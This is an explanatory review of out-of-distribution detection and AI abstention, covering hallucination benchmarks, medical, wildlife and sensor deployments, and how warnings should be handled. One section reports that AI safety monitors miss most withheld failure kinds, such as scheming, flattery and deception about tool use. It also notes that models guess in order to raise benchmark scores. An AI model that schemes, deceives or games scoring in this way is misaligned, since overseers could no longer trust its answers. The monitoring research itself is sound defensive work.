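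Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers after post-training partly because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a 90% target, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model does better to decline and get zero.

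### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A model can follow such a rule only if something indicates how likely its answer is to be right. One candidate is the probability the model gives to each token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. This probability also depends on wording. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one date may split it between "9 May" and "the ninth of May", which makes each look doubtful. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem, but a model that always gives the same wrong date will still appear confident.

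An accurate measure of a model's confidence in its answer can still fail to detect a faulty question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared a model's confidence when it answered correctly, when it answered wrongly and when the question had no answer. Confidence was higher for correct answers than in the other two cases, but it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. A system that declines in both of those cases may not need to tell them apart, but its user does, because the user needs to look up the answer in the first case and correct the question in the second.

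Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average under a language model, can reveal an unusual input before the model answers it. But one invented word in a long question about zebras hardly changes the average. Detectors can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's internal representations, but familiar and unfamiliar inputs may have similar representations, as can also happen with images.

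Asking the model is simpler, but the reply depends on how the request is worded. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to answer multiple-choice questions only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 100%, a model should always decline. The researchers tried 20 versions of this instruction on Gemma 3 27B, and with seven of them it declined at most 80% of the time.

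Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found that models' responses to unfamiliar terms also depend on whether the question assumes the terms are real. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens. Six fairly small models failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether these things exist, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the terms mean. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

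Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as a hallucination, which seems too strict for some terms. For example, a reader who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably guess that "levamisole dermatitis", one of their invented terms, means a skin inflammation caused by the drug. This objection is weaker when a model supplies a date or place of discovery.

### How often do current models decline?

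*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on answerable questions without search tools. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Overall scores range from −100 to 100.

Scores on the AA-Omniscience benchmark have risen quickly. In the first results, from late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. The real improvement is probably larger, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

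A model can score well and still answer many questions it should decline. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and scored 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share was only 4%, the lowest of any model, but its score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest share, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined nearly everything.

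The same trade-off appears in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models about people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of them correctly. Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which the researchers consider too many for the models to be useful.

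Other questions have no correct answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench, which mixes such questions with answerable ones so that a model cannot do well by always declining. Of the 8,220 questions in its test, 3,678 were unanswerable. These include questions that contain a false premise, leave out necessary information, or have answers that changed after the model's training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that larger models and stronger reasoning models are not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to decline such questions and explain why, matched or beat some much larger models.

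### Failures that safety training did not include

Developers often add a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. Testing whether it recognises new kinds of failure is difficult, because existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets that may already include those failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and deception about the use of software tools. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether a monitor catches the omitted kinds.

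They also combined the guard model with OOD detectors by adding a multiple of the detector's score to the guard's. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce the detection of familiar failures, which required no examples of the withheld kinds. Every monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar type. The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Withheld failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
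|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 90.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The guard model caught less than half as many withheld failures as familiar ones, and its detection rate ranged from zero to 83% across the seven kinds of failure. Adding both detectors raised the average by 7 points, a useful gain that still left more than half of the failures undetected. For three of the seven kinds, every method caught less than 20%. Using five guard models did not help, because they gave nearly the same scores. A model's rating of its own uncertainty caught only 10.3% of the withheld failures, but adding this rating to the guard model's score raised the guard model's average to 41.2%.

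Perplexity helped most when the language was unusual throughout a response, as in extreme flattery. Mahalanobis distance helped most when the network's representations of the conversations were far from its representations of both safe and unsafe training examples.

Larger models did better, but adding a detector could partly make up for a smaller model. The best combination of a detector and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without a detector. Training on more varied data helped less reliably. When Feng and colleagues added six of the seven withheld kinds to the training data and tested on the remaining one, results clearly improved for some kinds but changed little for most.

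The Swahili conversations were translations of safe ones, so only the language was unfamiliar. The distance detector flagged nearly all of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to its training data, it flagged 7.6% and still caught as many failures as before. Developers can therefore correct such false alarms with a few examples once they notice them, but the next unfamiliar language may cause the same problem.

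Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly in post-training. Its poor results on the withheld kinds of failure support this claim, because the underlying models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of many of those failures.

### When a system's actions affect its next input

Unlike an image classifier, an agent that steers a vehicle partly determines what it observes next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested out-of-distribution detectors on an agent that lands a spacecraft in LunarLander, a simple simulation. The agent receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. It had learned to land reliably through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

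Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. Two of the detectors measure how unusual the current readings are, by distance or by density. The others use:

- statistics of recent readings
- errors in predicting the next reading from the current one and the agent's action
- errors in reconstructing a reading
- disagreement between several models
- small deviations added up over time
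- the speed at which similar flights diverge

They then tested each detector on 20 flights for each of nine disturbances.

| Disturbance | Did it affect the flight itself? | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | No | Recent statistics | 99.9% |
| Readings shuffled over time | No | Recent statistics | 99.9% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | No | Recent statistics | 99.8% |
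| Sudden shift in all readings | No | Density | 99.7% |
| Movements amplified | Yes | Prediction error | 92.7% |
| Engine command stuck | Yes | Density | 91.9% |
| Movements amplified gradually | Yes | Prediction error | 86.9% |
| Readings delayed | No | Prediction error | 69.7% |
| Movements amplified only when the main engine fires | Yes | Prediction error | 63.6% |

The disturbances that are easy to detect produce readings, or patterns of readings, that are rare in normal flights. Delayed readings are hard to detect because their values are normal and only their timing is wrong. To catch 95% of the delayed readings, the best detector would also have to flag 85% of normal readings. A stuck engine command was easier to detect than one might expect, because the agent's repeated wrong action soon took the spacecraft to unusual positions.

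Several detectors' scores also rose towards the end of normal flights, so comparing the later part of a disturbed flight only with its beginning would have made this drift look like detection. Even on flights with no disturbance, the detector based on diverging flights had an AUROC of 81.2% in this comparison. The researchers therefore compared each disturbed moment with the same moment of a normal flight. That detector's average AUROC over the nine disturbances then fell from 90.1% to 53.9%, close to chance.

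Prediction error had the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, but was one of the slowest detectors to raise an alarm. Its alarm came on average 272 steps after the disturbance began, and only 334 steps remained in the flight. Its threshold was the highest score seen in normal flights set aside for this purpose, and many disturbed readings stayed below it. The detector based on recent statistics had a slightly lower AUROC, 83.9%, and raised its alarm after 49 steps.

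Mittag and colleagues call these results a worked example of their test framework. Results from one agent in one simulation can show that a detector for strange readings may miss a fault in their timing, and that a detector with good ranking may still not raise an early alarm. They don't establish which detector would work best on a robot with cameras, whose input has far more than eight numbers. Which disturbances were hardest to detect also depends on how strong the researchers made each one. When they amplified movements only slightly, the AUROC for prediction error fell from 92.7% to 60.8%. In five of the nine tests, they altered the recorded readings after the flight, so the agent could not react to the changes.

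## What happens when detectors are put to use, and what should follow a warning?

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to new categories. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 64.4% of new ones, the lowest rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues' supervised networks reached on mislabelled ImageNet pictures. The detector raises about 531 flags, of which 495 are false alarms and 36, or about one in 15, are correct.

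The detector accepts the other 64 new inputs along with 9,405 familiar ones. An accepted input has a 0.68% chance of being new, down from 1% before the test, so passing the test is only weak evidence that an input is familiar.

| Share of inputs that are new | New inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 36 | 495 | 6.7% |
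| 10% | 356 | 450 | 44% |
| 30% | 1,068 | 350 | 75% |

The detector and its threshold are the same in every row. Its warnings are nearly useless in a well-studied reserve but could be quite reliable in a forest where a third of the animals are missing from the training data.

### From a score to a probability

A familiarity score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance that the input is familiar, and softmax probabilities and conformal p-values do not give that chance either. To turn a score into a probability, we can use Bayes' rule:

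odds of "new" given the score = odds of "new" before × (share of new inputs with this score / share of familiar inputs with this score)

Suppose 10% of new inputs and 2% of familiar ones score between 0.6 and 0.7. A score in this range multiplies the odds that an input is new by five. If 1% of inputs are new, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 4.8%. If 15% are new, the probability is 47%. Suppose also that 5% of new inputs and 0.1% of familiar ones score below 0.2. Such a score multiplies the odds by 50, so the probability is 34% if 1% of inputs are new. The 6.7% in the table is an average over flags whose probabilities differ this widely.

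The rule is the same as for the Bayesian posterior of a new category, except that it uses one score instead of all the features. It also has the same weakness, because developers can measure how familiar inputs score on held-out data, but their estimate of how new inputs score depends on which examples they choose. If leopards are a familiar category, for example, almost none may score as low as an aeroplane, while many may score as low as a jaguar. A ratio measured on aeroplanes would then make the system far too confident that a low-scoring leopard was new.

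The starting odds need a separate estimate. The Good–Turing estimator or a partition model can provide one for rare species from the usual source, but a maintenance log would be more useful for judging the chance that someone has moved the camera. Once the system is running, its operators can check the resulting probabilities by looking up the true answers for inputs given about a 20% chance of being new. Roughly one in five of those inputs should be new.

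### When a flag is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an input is new. If a needless flag costs a and a missed novelty costs b, flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and accepting it has an expected cost of pb. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pb, which gives the rule

flag when p > a / (a + b)

If a needless flag wastes one minute of a ranger's time and missing an unfamiliar species adds an hour of later work, the system should flag any picture with more than a 1/61 chance (about 1.6%) of showing one. Flagging at this threshold could save time overall even if most flags were false.

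The rule also shows when a detector is worth using. In the opening example, the detector's errors cost 495a + 64.4b. Accepting every input would cost 100b, and flagging every input would cost 9,900a. The detector beats accepting everything only if a missed novelty costs at least 14 times as much as a needless flag. If it costs more than 146 times as much, flagging everything costs less than using the detector. A different threshold would change these limits, which is a reason to choose the threshold from the costs instead of fixing the acceptance rate for familiar inputs at 95%.

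### Deferral in cancer diagnosis

TRUECAM is a set of safeguards for neural networks that classify cancers from digital images of tissue slides. Researchers at Vanderbilt Health developed it with colleagues in Hong Kong. In a 2025 preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on networks that tell apart two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

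The system cuts each slide into small tiles. It discards ambiguous tiles, such as those that show inflamed but non-cancerous tissue, and checks whether the slide as a whole is outside the network's scope. Conformal prediction then produces a set of possible diagnoses. If the set contains both cancer types, the system leaves the diagnosis to a pathologist.

The lung data consisted of 941 slides from one American research collection and 1,306 from another. The out-of-scope inputs were 698 slides from 631 patients with other cancers. About two thirds of the patients with other cancers had bladder cancer, which can closely resemble lung cancer under the microscope. The detector's AUROC was 94.9% with Inception-v3, an older image network, compared with 87.6% for the same network without the safeguards.

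When the researchers mixed equal numbers of lung and non-lung patients and switched the detector off, the prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis for only 47.8% of patients, against a target of 95%. The expected figure is 47.5%, because the sets include only lung cancers and should therefore contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the lung patients and none of the others, such as those with bladder cancer.

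A threshold that caught 99% of the non-lung patients restored the coverage but also rejected 39% of the lung patients. With equal numbers of lung and non-lung patients, about 72% of the rejections would be correct. If only 1% of 10,000 patients were non-lung, the same threshold would catch 99 of them and reject 3,861 lung patients, so only 2.5% of the rejections would be correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold chosen on known examples may miss other kinds of input after deployment. To allow for this, the system enlarges its prediction sets when more out-of-scope patients are likely to go undetected. A set with both lung cancers is still wrong for a bladder cancer, but a pathologist will see the slide.

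Deferral reduced errors. At a target coverage of 95%, Inception-v3 with the safeguards misclassified fewer than four patients and gave no answer for about 15, while the original network misclassified 14. Deferred patients count as neither right nor wrong in this comparison. The preprint did not test what pathologists would do with the deferred patients or how often they would override the system's definite answers, and it calls for trials to find out.

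The best familiarity score depended on the network. For Inception-v3, a score based on the classification probabilities worked better than one based on distance from the training data. For CONCH, a newer network trained on a broad range of tissue images, the distance-based score worked better, with an AUROC of 98.4% compared with 75.0% for the probability-based score.

The study was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. According to Vanderbilt Health, the published version added real-world images from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tissue from other organs, including breast, brain and kidney. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work, also mentions a test with 46 classes of cancer, compared with two classes in the preprint. Vanderbilt Health reports that the system reliably detected out-of-scope inputs but gives no separate figures for the hospital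 images. Those images make the test more realistic, but PolyU describes the evaluation as computational experiments, and the evidence does not yet show how the system affects diagnosis in a working clinic.

### How the rejection rate changes the choice of detector

Internet providers and security teams classify network traffic to manage it or to find malware. Encryption hides the content, so classifiers increasingly rely on patterns such as the size and direction of packets. New applications also keep appearing. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues tested accuracy on recorded traffic that included classes the classifiers had not learned. Accuracy fell from 98% to 73% for a classifier of harmless and malicious traffic, and from 94% to 74% for a classifier of eight kinds of harmless application.

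They then compared two post-hoc detectors. ODIN slightly alters an input, softens the softmax probabilities and uses the highest one as a familiarity score. GradBP measures how much the network's internal values would have to change if training continued on the new input, and treats a large change as a sign of novelty. The table gives accuracy on the inputs each detector accepted.

| Share of all inputs rejected | Malware task, ODIN | Malware task, GradBP | Application task, ODIN | Application task, GradBP |
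|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 30% | 87% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| 50% | 87% | 99% | 96% | 93% |

At a rejection rate of 10%, GradBP and ODIN perform about equally well. At higher rates, GradBP is clearly better at the malware task, and ODIN is better at the application task. A team that tested the detectors at 10% and later allowed more rejections could easily be using the worse one for its task.

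Accuracy on accepted inputs does not account for known inputs that are wrongly rejected. At the 50% setting in the malware task, GradBP caught 98% of unknown traffic but also rejected 33% of known traffic. The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the test traffic was unknown. If only 1% were unknown, the same threshold would reject about 34% of all traffic, and only 2.9% of those rejections would be correct. The threshold for the 10% setting would catch only 30% of unknown traffic, but 9% of its rejections would be correct.

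The errors also differed in their consequences. All the unknown traffic in the malware task was malicious, so labelling it harmless was the most harmful mistake. ODIN missed 661 unknown samples when it rejected 31% of inputs, and the classifier labelled 659 of them harmless. GradBP missed 362 at almost the same rejection rate, and the classifier labelled 193 of them harmless. If the classifier labelled the other missed samples as malware, the system blocked them without recognising that they were new. AUROC weights all these misses equally, but a network operator would care more about the ones labelled harmless.

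Meiri and colleagues also added an "unknown" class to the network and trained it on examples of that class. In the malware task, the network caught 86% of unknown traffic and rejected only 2% of known traffic. But the training examples for the "unknown" class came from the same collection as the unknown test traffic, so the result may not carry over to malware from elsewhere. The same concern applies to the detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to unfamiliar datasets.

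### Wildlife alerts in the field

Wildlife cameras provide some evidence from actual use, though most of it concerns speed and reliability. Fergus describes Trap Tracker RT, software that classifies pictures as they arrive from a camera and emails an alert when it finds a species on a watchlist. Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya use it. An earlier system from the same group alerted staff within four minutes when it detected a pangolin in Uganda, and rangers in Kenya used its alerts to find and tag newborn mountain bongos, a rare antelope.

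Since September 2026, one Kenyan project has used email alerts to open a valve directly when its software detects an elephant. The valve is on the water supply to a well that the project shares with the local community. The site uses a single-stage model, of the kind that found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures in Fergus's retrospective test. He suggests both Kenyan sites could switch to the more accurate two-stage model. His comparison used recorded pictures, so it does not measure how often the valve stays closed when an elephant arrives or opens when none is there.

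These systems have no category for an unknown animal. By default, they send an alert if the confidence score for a watch-listed species is at least 50%, and as the softmax examples showed, the score for an unfamiliar animal can easily exceed that. Even known animals can set off the wrong alert. In the retrospective test, the two-stage model labelled 76 aardvark pictures as giant pangolins, which are heavily poached, although the test data contained none.

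Huo and colleagues point out that SpeciesNet, too, cannot identify species outside its training data. Its coarser fallback labels do not always lead to the right action. For example, an alert for buffalo will not go out if the label is "bovidae family". The coarser label was also wrong for 7.8% of the pictures in Fergus's test, as when SpeciesNet assigned an African antelope to the deer family.

In a bench test, a picture took 40 seconds to upload over a weak mobile connection. An early version of the software opened the file after one second, found no animal in it and sent no alert. No familiarity score would have caught this failure. The fix was to wait until the file had stopped growing and its end marker had arrived. Such checks can remove a whole group of strange inputs before they reach a detector.

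Insect monitoring has much more to gain from detecting new species. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) note in *Open-Insect* that some 90% of Earth's species may be unknown. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 98.4% on the Central American part of the Open-Insect benchmark. Their method learns a separate boundary around each known species, using other species as examples of unknowns. If the scores of known and unknown insects followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 92% of unknown insects while accepting 95% of known ones. In that case, 16% of the warnings would be right if 1% of insects were unknown, and 89% if 30% were. These estimates are based on results from benchmark pictures, and the share of unknown individuals in a trap may be far below the share of unknown species.

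### A detector that raised too many alarms

Weather stations provide the clearest example of detectors falling short in use. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO) runs a network of automatic stations south of the Sahara. Dust or debris can block a rain gauge, which then reads zero. Zero is also the most common correct reading, so it does not look unusual. A detector has to compare the gauge with its neighbours, but a mismatch does not always mean a fault, because rain can fall on one station and miss another a few kilometres away.

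Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, reports that the detector in use on the station network tended to raise too many false alarms. It also could not handle missing readings, which are common because the stations depend on mobile networks. The detector needed at least a year of data from each station and its neighbours, so new stations had no protection in their first year.

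Waiting can make an alarm more reliable. Suppose 1% of gauges are blocked, and a working gauge reads zero on 20% of days when all its neighbours report rain. A blocked gauge always reads zero, so one zero reading on such a day multiplies the odds of a blockage by five and gives a probability of 4.8%. If the days are independent, the probability reaches 20% after two such readings and 56% after three. A technician who must drive for hours may prefer to wait for the third, but if the gauge is blocked, the station loses data in the meantime.

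Comparing a rain gauge with its neighbours does not help when they fail together. A dust storm, for example, may block a whole group of gauges, so that they all record dry weather. In tests on real rainfall records with simulated blockages, Tematelewo found that existing methods struggled with large clusters of blocked gauges. Two new methods that assess all the stations jointly did better. The evidence for these remedies comes from simulations, although the false alarms were a problem in actual service.

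### What to do after a warning

Tematelewo divides the task into three steps: detect the novelty, characterise it and accommodate it. Characterising it matters because different kinds of novelty need different responses. An infrared picture of a leopard requires the system to adapt to a new kind of picture, a jaguar requires a new category, and mud on the lens requires someone to clean the camera. A familiarity score may be equally low for all three. The same thesis introduces a set of camera-trap pictures with several kinds of novelty, because most computer-vision systems handle only one.

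The simplest response to a warning is to abstain from classifying the input. This suits a wildlife survey that can leave out some pictures, but it distorts the results if the detector rejects some species more often than others. If the detector rejects 30% of night pictures and 5% of day pictures, the survey will undercount nocturnal animals.

A system that acts on its surroundings cannot just leave out an input; it needs a fallback, which may itself be risky. For self-driving cars, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a kangaroo that was absent from the training data and a familiar vehicle with an unusual trailer. Stopping for the kangaroo makes sense, but stopping on a motorway for the trailer could cause a collision. At ten frames a second, a detector that flags 5% of familiar frames would produce 1,800 false flags an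 hour, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar. A car would need to combine evidence over several frames, as the rain-gauge detector does over several days, but it has much less time. The driving benchmarks that the review lists use recorded or synthetic scenes, so they cannot measure how a fallback affects traffic.

The least drastic safe action is often to withhold one step while the rest of the system continues. A camera system that controls the water supply to a well could store a doubtful picture and alert a ranger without opening the valve. This only works if the delay does no harm, and waiting at a dry well may harm an elephant.

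Asking a person brings in knowledge that the system lacks, but it takes time. At one minute each, the 531 flags in the opening example would take almost nine hours to review, and only 36 of them would be new inputs. Someone who sees 14 false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss flags too quickly.

The cost rule changes slightly when every flag goes to a reviewer. The review then costs a even if the input is new, and it prevents the loss b only if the reviewer recognises the novelty. If the reviewer does so with probability q, deferral is worthwhile when

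p > a / (q × b)

If a review takes one minute, the loss is 60 minutes and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is 1.7%. It rises to 3.3% if the reviewer recognises only half of the new cases. When more flags exceed the threshold than anyone can review, reviewers make the best use of their time by starting with the highest p × q × b. This may put a probable but unimportant novelty below a less probable one that could do serious harm.

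Using reviewers outside the organisation also means sending them the pictures, which can compromise people's privacy and endanger animals. Fergus cites a survey in which more than 90% of researchers said their camera traps had photographed people, usually by accident, and pictures of rhinos show poachers where to find them. His software can keep every picture on the site's own network, but outside experts then cannot see the doubtful ones.

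### Turning flagged inputs into new categories

In open-world recognition, a warning is the start of a longer cycle:

1. The system classifies familiar inputs and sets aside the ones it rejects.
2. It groups similar rejected inputs.
3. A person checks the groups and names the genuine new categories.
4. Developers add these categories to the classifier, keeping old examples in the training data so that it does not forget them.
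5. They set a new threshold for rejection.

Zhang and colleagues proposed but did not test a cycle of this kind for TRUECAM, in which pathologists' labels for deferred slides would gradually extend the system's scope.

Steps 1 and 2 are harder than they sound. In the opening example, the rejected pile contains 495 familiar inputs and 36 new ones. If the new ones come from six species, each species has six pictures on average, mixed in with many bad pictures of known animals. The other 64 new pictures are in the accepted pile, so the grouping leaves them out. They are also the new pictures that most resemble known species, so the rejected ones give a distorted idea of what the new categories look like.

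Generalised category discovery avoids this by sorting accepted and rejected inputs together. It starts with a labelled collection of known categories and an unlabelled collection that mixes known and new ones. Usually, a network first learns features that place altered copies of the same picture close together, and does the same for pictures that share a label. A clustering method then divides all the pictures into groups, keeping labelled pictures of the same category together. Groups without labelled pictures are candidates for new categories. The method needs to know or estimate the number of categories, and estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data, as Miller and Harrison showed for Dirichlet process mixtures.

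Researchers report separate accuracies for old and new categories, since the combined figure can hide poor results on the new ones. Suppose the unlabelled collection has 60 leopards, which are a known category, 25 jaguars and 15 tapirs. The method produces these groups:

| Group | Leopards | Jaguars | Tapirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 15 |

New groups have no names, so the evaluation matches groups to categories in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. Here A is leopard, B is jaguar and C is tapir. The accuracy is 55/60, or 92%, on the old category and 28/40, or 70%, on the new ones. Overall it is 83%, and it would rise to 90% with ten times as many leopards sorted equally well. The matching uses the true labels, which nobody has in a real application, so someone still has to look at group B and decide whether it is a new species or a set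 of unusual-looking leopards.

On-the-fly discovery, the task that DP-BOA addresses, is even harder because the system must assign each picture to a group as it arrives. An early mistake can then lead the system to put later pictures in the wrong group.

Adding categories can make the classifier worse at the old ones. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* found that every model it tested did worse when the candidate list grew from the species known at each camera to 1,096 classes, because more of the classes looked alike. For example, a jaguar class is useful in Brazil, but in Africa it would mainly add a wrong label that the classifier could give to leopards.

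### When conditions drift

Inputs can change gradually after deployment. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts electricity demand from past use, temperature and humidity, and fails as the climate changes and people install renewable energy. Such drift can change how familiar inputs score, so that a threshold set to accept 95% of them no longer does. It can also change how common new categories are.

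The number of flags does not distinguish between these changes. Suppose the detector in the opening example used to flag 5.3% of inputs and now flags 6.5%. New categories may have risen from 1% to 5% of inputs, or rain on the lens may have raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.2%. Checking 100 random flags would usually show which had happened, because about 27 would be correct in the first case and about five in the second.

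Without such checks, an operator could try to estimate the share of new inputs from the detector's known error rates:

share of new inputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the original figures, this gives (5.3% − 5%) / (35.6% − 5%), or about 1%. But if the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 5.3%, the true share could be almost zero with the same number of flags. The formula also assumes that the next new species will be as easy to detect as the examples used to measure the detection rate.

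Operators also need to check some accepted inputs, because these include the new inputs that the detector misses. When 0.68% of accepted inputs are new, operators would have to examine about 440 to find three new ones on average. If they examine 300 at random and find no new ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share that is new.

The threshold can be adjusted automatically so that the system always flags the same share of inputs. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, and it works if the drift affects only the appearance of familiar inputs. But if new categories become common, it makes the detector less sensitive to them. With the share of flags fixed at 5% and new categories making up 20% of inputs, even a perfect detector would catch at most a quarter of the new inputs. It is safer to set the threshold from recent inputs that a person has confirmed as familiar,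 and to let the number of flags rise with the share of new inputs.
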